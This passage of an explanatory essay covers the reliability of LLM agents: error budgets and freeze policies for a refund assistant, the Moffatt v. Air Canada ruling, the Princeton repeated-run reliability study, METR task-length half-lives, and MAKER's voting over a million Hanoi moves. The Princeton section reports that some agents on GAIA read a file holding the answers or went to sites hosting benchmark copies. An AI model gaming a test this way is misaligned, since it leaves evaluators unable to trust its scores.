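Suppose somebody restores the old policy page by accident, and wrong answers rise from 4% to 12%. The burn rate is only 2.4, so neither paging alert fires. The three-day alert fires after about nine hours, when the three-day average passes 5%. By then, about 450 customers have received a wrong answer. This assumes the shop first corrects for the judge's errors. On the judge's raw grades, the normal failure rate is 8%, a burn rate of 1.6, so the alert would always be on and people would learn to ignore it.

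The shop can detect a change in the failure rate without knowing the true rate. If traffic is even, the assistant handles about 417 conversations an hour, and the judge normally rejects about 33 of them. By chance alone, that number would go above 50 only about once a month. If the old page came back, the judge would reject about 58 an hour, so an alert set at more than 50 would probably fire within the first hour. Human grades are better for measuring the budget, but for detecting a change, the judge's speed matters more than its accuracy.

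Indicators with little traffic need different treatment. If the assistant makes ten refunds in an hour at night and gets two amounts wrong, the failure rate is 20%, which is a burn rate of 20 against an objective of 99%. For services with little traffic, Google suggests options such as using longer windows, pooling related services and generating artificial requests, though it warns that successful artificial requests can hide the failures of real ones. For refunds, a longer window is probably enough, because the shop can correct a wrong payment the next morning.

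### What a spent budget should halt

Thurgood's policy for the imaginary game service halts nearly all changes once the error budget runs out. The refund assistant should follow the same rule, including for changes that need not involve program code, such as editing the prompt (the assistant's written instructions), swapping the model, replacing a policy page, or raising the largest refund it can make without approval. Changes to the judge should also stop, since a more lenient judge would make the budget appear to refill.

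A freeze works best when changes cause most failures, as they do at Google. The refund assistant gives wrong answers every day even if nobody changes it. If its normal failure rate were 6%, it would always be over a 5% budget, and a strict freeze would block the prompt edits that might lower the rate. The freeze policy therefore has to exempt fixes for the failures that used up the budget, provided the fixes pass the test set. It should also require a step that reduces harm immediately, such as handing policy questions to people if the assistant is misquoting the shop's policy, or having a person approve each refund if it is getting amounts wrong.

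Separate budgets help the shop choose that step, but it can't freeze prompt edits for one budget at a time. One prompt governs everything the assistant does, so an edit meant to make it friendlier could also change how it calculates a refund. When any of the three budgets runs out, the shop should stop all ordinary prompt edits.

The shop also has to decide when a freeze ends. Google recommends a rolling four-week window, because customers don't forget an outage when a new month begins. But the assistant's normal 4% failure rate already uses 80% of its budget, which makes recovery slow. Suppose the old page is back for five days and the failure rate rises to 12%. The budget runs out on the fourth day. The team removes the page at the end of the fifth, but the 28-day total of failures doesn't fall below the budget of 14,000 until day 30. A strict rule would freeze changes for almost four weeks.

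One of the staged policies published by Google Cloud avoids this. An alert first warns the reliability engineers, who then ask the developers for help. The engineers block releases only if the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the root cause. Google Cloud (2018) also warned that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up, and some of the releases that follow will almost certainly be broken.

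GitLab has a milder rule for its conventional software, with an error budget of 20 minutes every 28 days. A team that exceeds its budget must put reliability ahead of new features, and it may face further restrictions only after doing so three months in a row. Teams can ask for a temporary exception if they give a business reason and a date for reviewing it. The shop could adopt the written exceptions, but three months is too long to wait when customers are acting on wrong answers.

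Telukunta, Lilis and Baron go further in *The CASE Framework* (2026), proposing that an agent's autonomy should rise and fall with its remaining budget. While plenty is left, the agent may do more on its own. As the budget shrinks, people make more of its decisions, and when the budget is gone, all expansion stops. Reducing autonomy suits the refund assistant better than a freeze alone, because it reduces the harm from errors that no change caused. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms in their paper at large companies, but none of its three studies tests whether adjusting autonomy this way works.

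Using an unspent budget as a reason to expand autonomy is more dangerous. The coffee company's release check found no failures in 100 conversations, so a budget based on it would have been unspent, and the agent would have been given more autonomy under this rule. A low rate of misquoted policies is also weak evidence that the assistant can safely make larger refunds. The shop should expand autonomy only if it has evidence about the new task and people have recently checked the judge.

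A shop can also use the unused part of its error budget to save money. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes a cache that stores a model's answers and reuses them for similar questions, which avoids the cost of running the model again. A reused answer is sometimes wrong, because similar questions can need different answers. The cache reuses more answers until its errors approach a set limit. If the refund assistant fails in 4% of conversations, the shop could allow 2,800 more failures from reused answers every 28 days. But the cache learns which of its answers are correct by comparing them with the model's, so its mistakes add to any the model makes.

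### Where the target comes from

I haven't yet justified the 95% target. One way to set a target is from current performance. In Google's example, a service that succeeded on 97.123% of requests over four weeks gets a first target of 97%. Google considers this a reasonable start if the team has no other information and revises the target later. The method is too lenient for a new assistant, because one that misleads one customer in six would get a target of 83% and meet it. If customers need more than the assistant can deliver yet, Google suggests an aspirational target, which the team tracks without triggering the error budget policy each time the assistant misses it.

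Another source is what users will tolerate. Underwood says many users of AI models would accept noticeably lower reliability in exchange for twice the capacity. Those users can see when the service is down and know what they are getting in return, but a customer given a wrong deadline doesn't know about the error. Google recommends comparing budget losses with support tickets to check that the indicator matches what users experience. In one of its examples, users filed 40 tickets on a day when the service lost none of its budget. The shop should make the same comparison, but complaints about wrong deadlines will probably arrive weeks late, when the parcels come back.

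The shop could also use its own staff as a baseline. If people answering the same questions are right 97% of the time, a target of 95% means accepting worse service in return for lower costs. The comparison is fair only if graders don't know who wrote each answer and both sides get the same mix of questions. The assistant hands its hardest cases to the staff, so without the same mix they may look worse than they are. Even if the assistant matches the staff's average, the errors aren't equivalent. Different employees tend to make different mistakes, but one forgotten page can lead the assistant to mislead every customer who asks about the deadline.

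A team can also base its target on risk. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a failure budget for each class of use, and allows a customer-service chatbot at most 5 weighted failures per 1,000 requests. If each failure had a weight of one, this would allow the shop 1,400 failures in 28 days, a tenth of what its own target permits. The limit of 5 isn't necessarily right, but the gap shows that the shop's 95% target is a choice that someone has to justify.

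### Moffatt v. Air Canada

All of these methods set a target for the operator's own use. A customer who receives one of the 14,000 permitted wrong answers has not agreed to that target. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's message had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly. Air Canada never explained what kind of program the chatbot was, so the case may not have involved a language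 model.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

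The case carries limited legal weight. Business Law Today treats the decision as a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools, but notes that the tribunal is not a court. In an email discussion that month titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially.

The tribunal did not consider how often the chatbot was right, and a 95% success rate would not have given Moffatt the cheaper fare. But the law required reasonable care, not perfection, so records showing that a company measured its errors and fixed them quickly might help its defence in another case. The same records might hurt its defence if they showed that the company knew about thousands of wrong answers and accepted them.

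The customer who sent her shoes back on day 45 is in a similar position. She has the promise in writing, and the shop may not be protected by giving the correct return period on another page, since that didn't protect Air Canada. The shop could decide in advance to honour such promises and budget for them. At the rates assumed earlier, the assistant makes 560 promises in 28 days that the shop would otherwise break. If the average refund is $80, honouring them would cost $44,800, which managers can compare with the cost of making the assistant more accurate.

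## Measuring reliability over repeated runs: the Princeton study of 15 models

Two refund assistants can both have a 95% success rate but fail in different ways. One always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, so the team can find those questions and send them to people. The other has a 5% chance of getting any given question wrong, which leaves the team with no particular questions to send. The team has to run each test case several times to tell the assistants apart, because a single run would give both about the same score.

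In February 2026, researchers at Princeton University, including Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, released a study based on repeated runs and revised it that June. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and publish the scores on the university's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. They conclude that 24 months of progress made agents much more accurate but only a little more reliable.

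### One task, five runs

Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent. AI developers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For five runs,

pass@5 = 1 − 0.2^5 = 99.97%

A stricter measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed:

pass^5 = 0.8^5 = 33%

Pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt, as a programmer can by running the code. A customer gets whichever answer the model gives, so pass^k is closer to what the shop needs to know. If five customers ask the same question, pass^5 is the chance that all five get a right answer.

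The Princeton team's own measure is outcome consistency, which it calculates for each task and then averages:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if every run ends the same way, 0.36 if 80% succeed, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

The formula in the study's first version wrongly included a standard correction for small samples. As a result, a task solved in four runs out of five came out at −0.25, which the software raised to zero. Every task with mixed results therefore scored the same as a coin toss. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the Princeton researchers corrected it.

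Even the corrected formula gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. An agent that solves a task half the time can't succeed in exactly half of five runs, and sometimes it succeeds or fails in all five, so its average score would be 0.2 instead of 0. For a task with an 80% success rate, the average score would be 0.49 instead of 0.36.

### The twelve metrics

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics, which the researchers group into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

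| Dimension | Metric | How the researchers calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks |
| | Choice of actions | 1 − the average distance between the mixes of actions in two successful runs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − (edits needed to turn one successful run's sequence into another's / length of the longer one) |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
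| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded requests / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy |
| | Discrimination | Probability that a solved task got higher confidence than a failed one |
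| | Brier score | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity, counting only tasks with a broken rule |

An agent that solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the shop decide which conversations to pass to a person. For that the shop needs discrimination. An agent scores 1 on discrimination if it was always more confident about the tasks it solved than the ones it failed, and 0.5 if its confidence was unrelated to which tasks it solved. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination.

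Princeton University's *Methodology* defines overall reliability as the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. Predictability is the Brier score alone, and robustness is the average of its three ratios.

The overall reliability score excludes safety because a good average can hide a rare disaster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of the customer-service tasks, but its safety score was 0.96 because the formula multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations. Including that score would have raised the model's overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90.

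### How the researchers ran the tests

The researchers used two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code, and its grader compares each answer with the known correct one. In τ-bench, a simulated customer comes to an airline's agent with requests such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, and the grader checks whether the airline's database ends up as it should. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had faults.

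The researchers planned to run each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, leaving only the small variation that comes from how servers process requests. The reasoning models don't allow that setting, so the researchers ran those at their defaults. An assistant that runs at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

To test robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. They also changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM", and made each tool call fail with probability 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to judge from the traces whether the agent had broken any rules.

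### More accurate, slightly more consistent

Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 models' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table compares older and newer models, with figures from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google and its pages for OpenAI's models, such as *GPT-5.2*.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
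|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.61 for consistency on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model, and neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable there than its predecessor. The researchers suggest that consistency is easier on τ-bench because the agent has only a few tools to choose from, whereas a web search can go in many directions.

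The published τ-bench scores appear to come from only three runs of each of the 26 tasks instead of five, because GPT-5.5's 79.5% fits 62 successes in 78 runs but no number of successes in 130. If so, the outcome consistency of 0.829 on Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* page means that all three runs had the same outcome on 21 tasks, and the older GPT-5.2's score of 0.795 means that they did on 20, a difference of one task.

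The same arithmetic gives a real example of the gap between pass@k and pass^k. GPT-5.5 must have solved 23 or 24 of the tasks in at least one of the three runs, and 18 or 19 in all three. A developer could truthfully report about 90% using pass@3 or about 70% using pass^3.

Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. The researchers see this as a weakness in planning, but the metrics make some gap likely. Suppose the refund assistant looks up the purchase, looks up the policy and then issues the refund, but swaps the two lookups in the next run. It scores 1 for its choice of actions and only 0.33 for their order, even though the order of the lookups may not matter to the shop.

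Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs differ more.

### Confidence improved more than warning signs

Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its actual success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench, rising from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, discrimination didn't improve noticeably, and some of the newest models did worse.

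Higher accuracy alone would account for about half of the gain in predictability from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, even with no improvement in detecting errors. An agent that solved 60.3% of tasks and reported 60.3% confidence every time would have a Brier score of 0.76. With both at 79.5%, the score would be 0.84. GPT-5.2 scored 0.69, worse than the first figure, and GPT-5.5 only matched the second.

This also affects the headline comparison between accuracy and reliability. The two use different scales, and average reliability had little room to rise because most robustness scores were already close to 1. The average could rise only slightly even if some of its parts improved more. The separate scores for consistency and discrimination are better evidence of what has stalled.

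### Rewording and tool faults

Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many were sensitive to rewording. The researchers found this counterintuitive, since a failed tool seems more serious than a typo. Rewording reduced accuracy only slightly for most of the leading models on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. An agent that misreads a GAIA question may start the wrong search and build on the results.

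However, the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the researchers' pseudocode, the test software retries a failed tool call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. This may explain much of the agents' apparent robustness.

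The rewording test could instead be too harsh. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was told to preserve every detail, but the only checks the researchers describe stripped formatting and discarded very short texts. If a new version left out a date, the agent would lose marks for GPT-4o's mistake.

### Broken rules

Newer models broke rules far less often. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the March 2024 model broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Every model's most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund. GPT-4o identified the violations, so these results are subject to the usual errors of a model judge.

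### When the answer key is wrong

Other researchers had found the faults in τ-bench's 24 excluded tasks. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version lists wrong passenger details in the answers, unclear instructions, and requests for dates already in the past. Some answers contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that could not be cancelled under the policy, so an agent that followed the rules would fail the task.

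In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* results, the model was set to reason at length and solved 51.6% of all 50 tasks, with a calibration score of 0.68. On the 26 sound tasks alone, its accuracy was 67.7% and its calibration score was 0.81. Bad answer keys lower the calibration score because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the grader marks it wrong. The faults may not explain all of the difference, since the excluded tasks may also have been harder.

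Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability and safety for almost every model, but not consistency or robustness. An agent can fail a wrongly marked task five times out of five, so a wrong answer key doesn't necessarily make it look inconsistent. Repeated runs therefore won't reveal a mistake in the shop's own test set. Somebody has to read the cases the assistant always fails and check whether the expected answer is right.

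GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. One file they could access contained the answer to the task, and some agents went directly to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both before publishing the revised scores. It also found that missing software had made every spreadsheet task fail, and these uniform failures would have raised the agents' consistency scores.

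### Consistent failure

An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a model that answered 12.9% of questions correctly scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, while GPT-5.5 scores 0.60. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.76 with an accuracy of 20.5%. If it ran each task three times, it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks every time.

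The researchers chose this definition to separate consistency from ability. They argue that an agent that succeeds on a fixed set of tasks is easier to manage than one that might fail on any of them. That is true for a shop that can route the failing tasks to people, but only once it knows which tasks those are. Outcome consistency can't rank assistants by itself, so the shop would do better to report accuracy together with pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure.

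Suppose the assistant passes 95% of runs on the shop's test set, with five runs per case. If pass^5 is also 95%, the same 5% of cases fail every time, and the team should fix those. If pass^5 is about 77%, the failures are spread randomly across cases, and the shop needs checks that cover every conversation. Real results will probably fall between the two.

The researchers recommend that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to full use, and that they demand more of agents that act without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks might still be useful to a programmer who reads everything it writes, but a customer service agent's answers reach the customer before anyone has checked them.

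A company should base any such threshold on its own tests. The Princeton scores cover only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and the researchers acknowledge that another design could produce a very different profile. Twenty-six airline tasks are also too few to distinguish between models with similar scores.

### ReliabilityBench

The Princeton team changed one condition at a time, but a real customer may send a badly worded request while the refund tool is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines such conditions in a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), which is the probability that all k runs succeed when requests are reworded with strength ε and tools fail at a rate set by λ. Ordinary code checks the final state of the system, so the results don't depend on a model judge.

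He tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. He used two agent designs for each model, with two runs per condition. Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%, which supports the Princeton finding that wording matters.

The evidence on faults is less clear. Gupta reports that when 15 to 20% of tool calls failed, success fell by 7.5% with one agent design and 10% with the other. But in a separate experiment at the same fault level, agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs, about as often as Gemini did on requests that weren't reworded. He also concludes that rate limits, where a tool temporarily refuses requests, do more damage than timeouts, based on 75 successes out of 80 with rate limits and 79 out of 80 with timeouts.

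Gupta advises companies to expect 70 to 80% in live use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. Evidence from twenty tasks and two models can't support this as a general rule.

### Would a better model be enough?

By late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 models, the newest from May. Its scores don't cover later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and the gap between accuracy and reliability may have changed since then.

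Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that reliability will improve on its own as models do, since an agent that solves every task is consistent and can be certain of every answer without being wrong. The researchers accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests, and that developers keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

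The point about equal accuracy is convincing. The one about harder tests is weaker for anyone whose task stays the same, because a new benchmark doesn't make customers' questions about returning shoes any harder. If a future model answers each of those questions correctly 99% of the time, pass^5 will be at least 95%, and most of the inconsistency will be gone without any separate work on it. The shop would still have 2,800 wrong answers every 28 days and would want to know whether they came from the same few questions.

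## Errors across many steps: the million-step experiment and the limits of voting

The arithmetic of repeated runs also applies within a single task when every step has to succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of making no mistakes over 100 steps, and a 0.004% chance over 1,000 steps. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% raises the chance over 1,000 steps to 37%.

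This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Agents sometimes notice and correct errors, so the calculation isn't a forecast for any particular agent.

### Half-lives and task length

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested agents on 170 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and recorded how long people take to do the same tasks. It scores each agent by the length of task, measured in human time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the early 2025 results, that length was 59 minutes.

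Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Statisticians call this chance a hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls with task length as radioactivity decays with time, and the 59 minutes are a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The length at any other success rate p follows from

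length at p = length at 50% × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

At 99% success the factor is 0.0145, or 1/69. A model that completes 59-minute tasks half the time would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about 51 seconds. At 80% the formula gives 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

Ord's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's more complicated one. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can mean failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

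He gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one extra parameter:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the task length and s sets the scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.6, the task length at 99% success is about 1/1,160 of the length at 50%. For an agent with a half-life of an hour, that is 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds if the failure rate were constant. But METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that figures for 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain", though much useful work needs at least that level.

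### Why a falling failure rate may be an illusion

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall over time even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half 10%. Average success is 63% on ten-minute tasks and 47% on twenty-minute ones. A single constant rate that gave 63% at ten minutes would give only 39% at twenty, so the failure rate appears to fall as agents work. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

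In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that success curves alone cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's data, they gave no evidence of a falling rate, and for several leading models they suggested a rising one. Both findings depend on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task.

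Zhao tested the assumption and found that it failed. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 chains of multiplications and additions in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted every version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was about 32 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

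The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. These are arithmetic exercises and may not resemble an agent's work on a real project. But they show that a model's error rate per step isn't fixed, and that engineers may be able to lower it by giving the model less at a time.

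### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and their system, MAKER, made all of them correctly. In earlier tests by other researchers, reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution themselves failed completely beyond about eight disks (255 moves), according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025).

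MAKER uses a separate model call for each of about a million moves. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which are the only parts of the history included in the next prompt.

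For each move, MAKER collects replies until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Engineers usually try to repair a badly formatted reply, but Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that bad formatting and great length often came with confused reasoning. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER therefore discards any reply that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens before it can count as a vote, and asks again.

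Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong. They then calculated the value of k and the cost needed for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. These are some of their results.

| Model | Wrong moves | k needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
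| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.69% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |

The cheapest option was gpt-oss-20B, even though it made 16 times as many mistakes as gpt-4.1-mini. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the open model's host, which matters when a program makes millions of calls. They set the temperature to 0 for the first vote on each move and to 0.1 for the rest.

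### The mathematics of the vote

Suppose a reply is right with probability p, and all wrong replies agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The vote ends when one side leads by k. If the right answer wins after n wrong votes, it has n + k votes, and that sequence has probability p^(n+k) × (1−p)^n. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1−p)^(n+k) × p^n. The first is more likely than the second by a factor of (p/(1−p))^k, whatever n is. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

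1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is this number raised to the power s.

At p = 0.99, the model would make about 10,500 mistakes over the 1,048,575 moves without voting. The ratio (1−p)/p is 1/99, so with k = 3 the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps, and the chance of completing every move without a mistake is about 34%. With k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and that chance rises to 99%.

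At this level of accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote cuts the error rate of each step by a factor of 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In most steps the first k replies agree and voting stops there, so voting multiplies the number of model calls by little more than k.

Voting depends on small steps, because two long replies count as the same vote only if they match throughout. At 99% accuracy per move, a reply containing 1,000 moves would be completely right about once in 23,000 attempts. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, solving the puzzle in pieces that large would cost more than 10,000 times as much as solving it one move at a time.

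The Hanoi puzzle was easy to split up because the researchers supplied the strategy. They distinguish finding a plan (insight) from following it (execution), and the MAKER experiment tested only execution. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle. In a smaller experiment on multiplying large numbers, models also had to divide the work themselves, by splitting each problem into simpler ones and voting on the splits. That system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones at the highest settings of k. Many tasks can't be divided this neatly, and models can't vote on the steps of a plan until the plan has been found.

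### Steps where the wrong answer is ahead

The formula also assumes that p is the same at every step. Suppose instead that the model's most likely answer is wrong on one step in 100,000. The puzzle would contain about ten such steps, and voting would probably fail on most of them. Requiring a larger lead would make failure on these steps more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance of getting each vote, it wins 23% of the time with a required lead of 3, but only 2% of the time with a lead of 10.

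An average error rate can't reveal this. Ten bad steps in a million would add about 0.001 percentage points to gpt-4.1-mini's measured 0.22%.

Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps to look for repeated errors, and no step went wrong both times. But by the 3/n rule for tests without failures, steps that always go wrong could still make up as much as 0.03% of the puzzle, or about 300 moves. In the full run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, especially when the researchers kept long replies and repaired bad formatting. Discarding suspect replies reduced these double errors, and the researchers think doing so may be critical on long tasks.

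Move 10,241 took 18 votes to reach a lead of 3, so the right answer had at most 10 of them, although the step appeared no harder than its neighbours. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In some replies, the model read one list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The top disk was disk 2, so the move was illegal. The wrong votes were split between two answers because the replies placed disk 13 at different positions on the peg. If they had all given the same position, the wrong answer would have been harder to beat.

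Voting would not help with the refund assistant's forgotten policy page, because every call that reads the page will get the same 60 days and the vote will be unanimous.

### From vacuum tubes to language models

John von Neumann worked out the theory behind such schemes in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), when computers used vacuum tubes that often failed. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. At intervals, devices he called majority organs compared several copies of the signal and passed on whichever value most of them had. These devices could fail too, but von Neumann showed that if they failed rarely enough, larger bundles could make the whole machine as reliable as its builder wanted. The bundles in his examples needed thousands of wires.

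Two conditions in his work are relevant to language models. The components have to fail independently, and a machine with a single final component can't be more reliable than that component. MAKER easily meets the second condition because ordinary code counts the votes, but independence is a problem.

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams to do the same job would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified missile-defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed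 together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Although the students had not copied from each other, different students made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the computer rounds its numbers. Voting among the programs could still have prevented many failures, but far fewer than if the programs had failed independently.

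Language models have even more in common than those students, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. A team that upgrades all its voters may therefore lose some of the diversity it was relying on.

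Repeated runs of one agent are also far from independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

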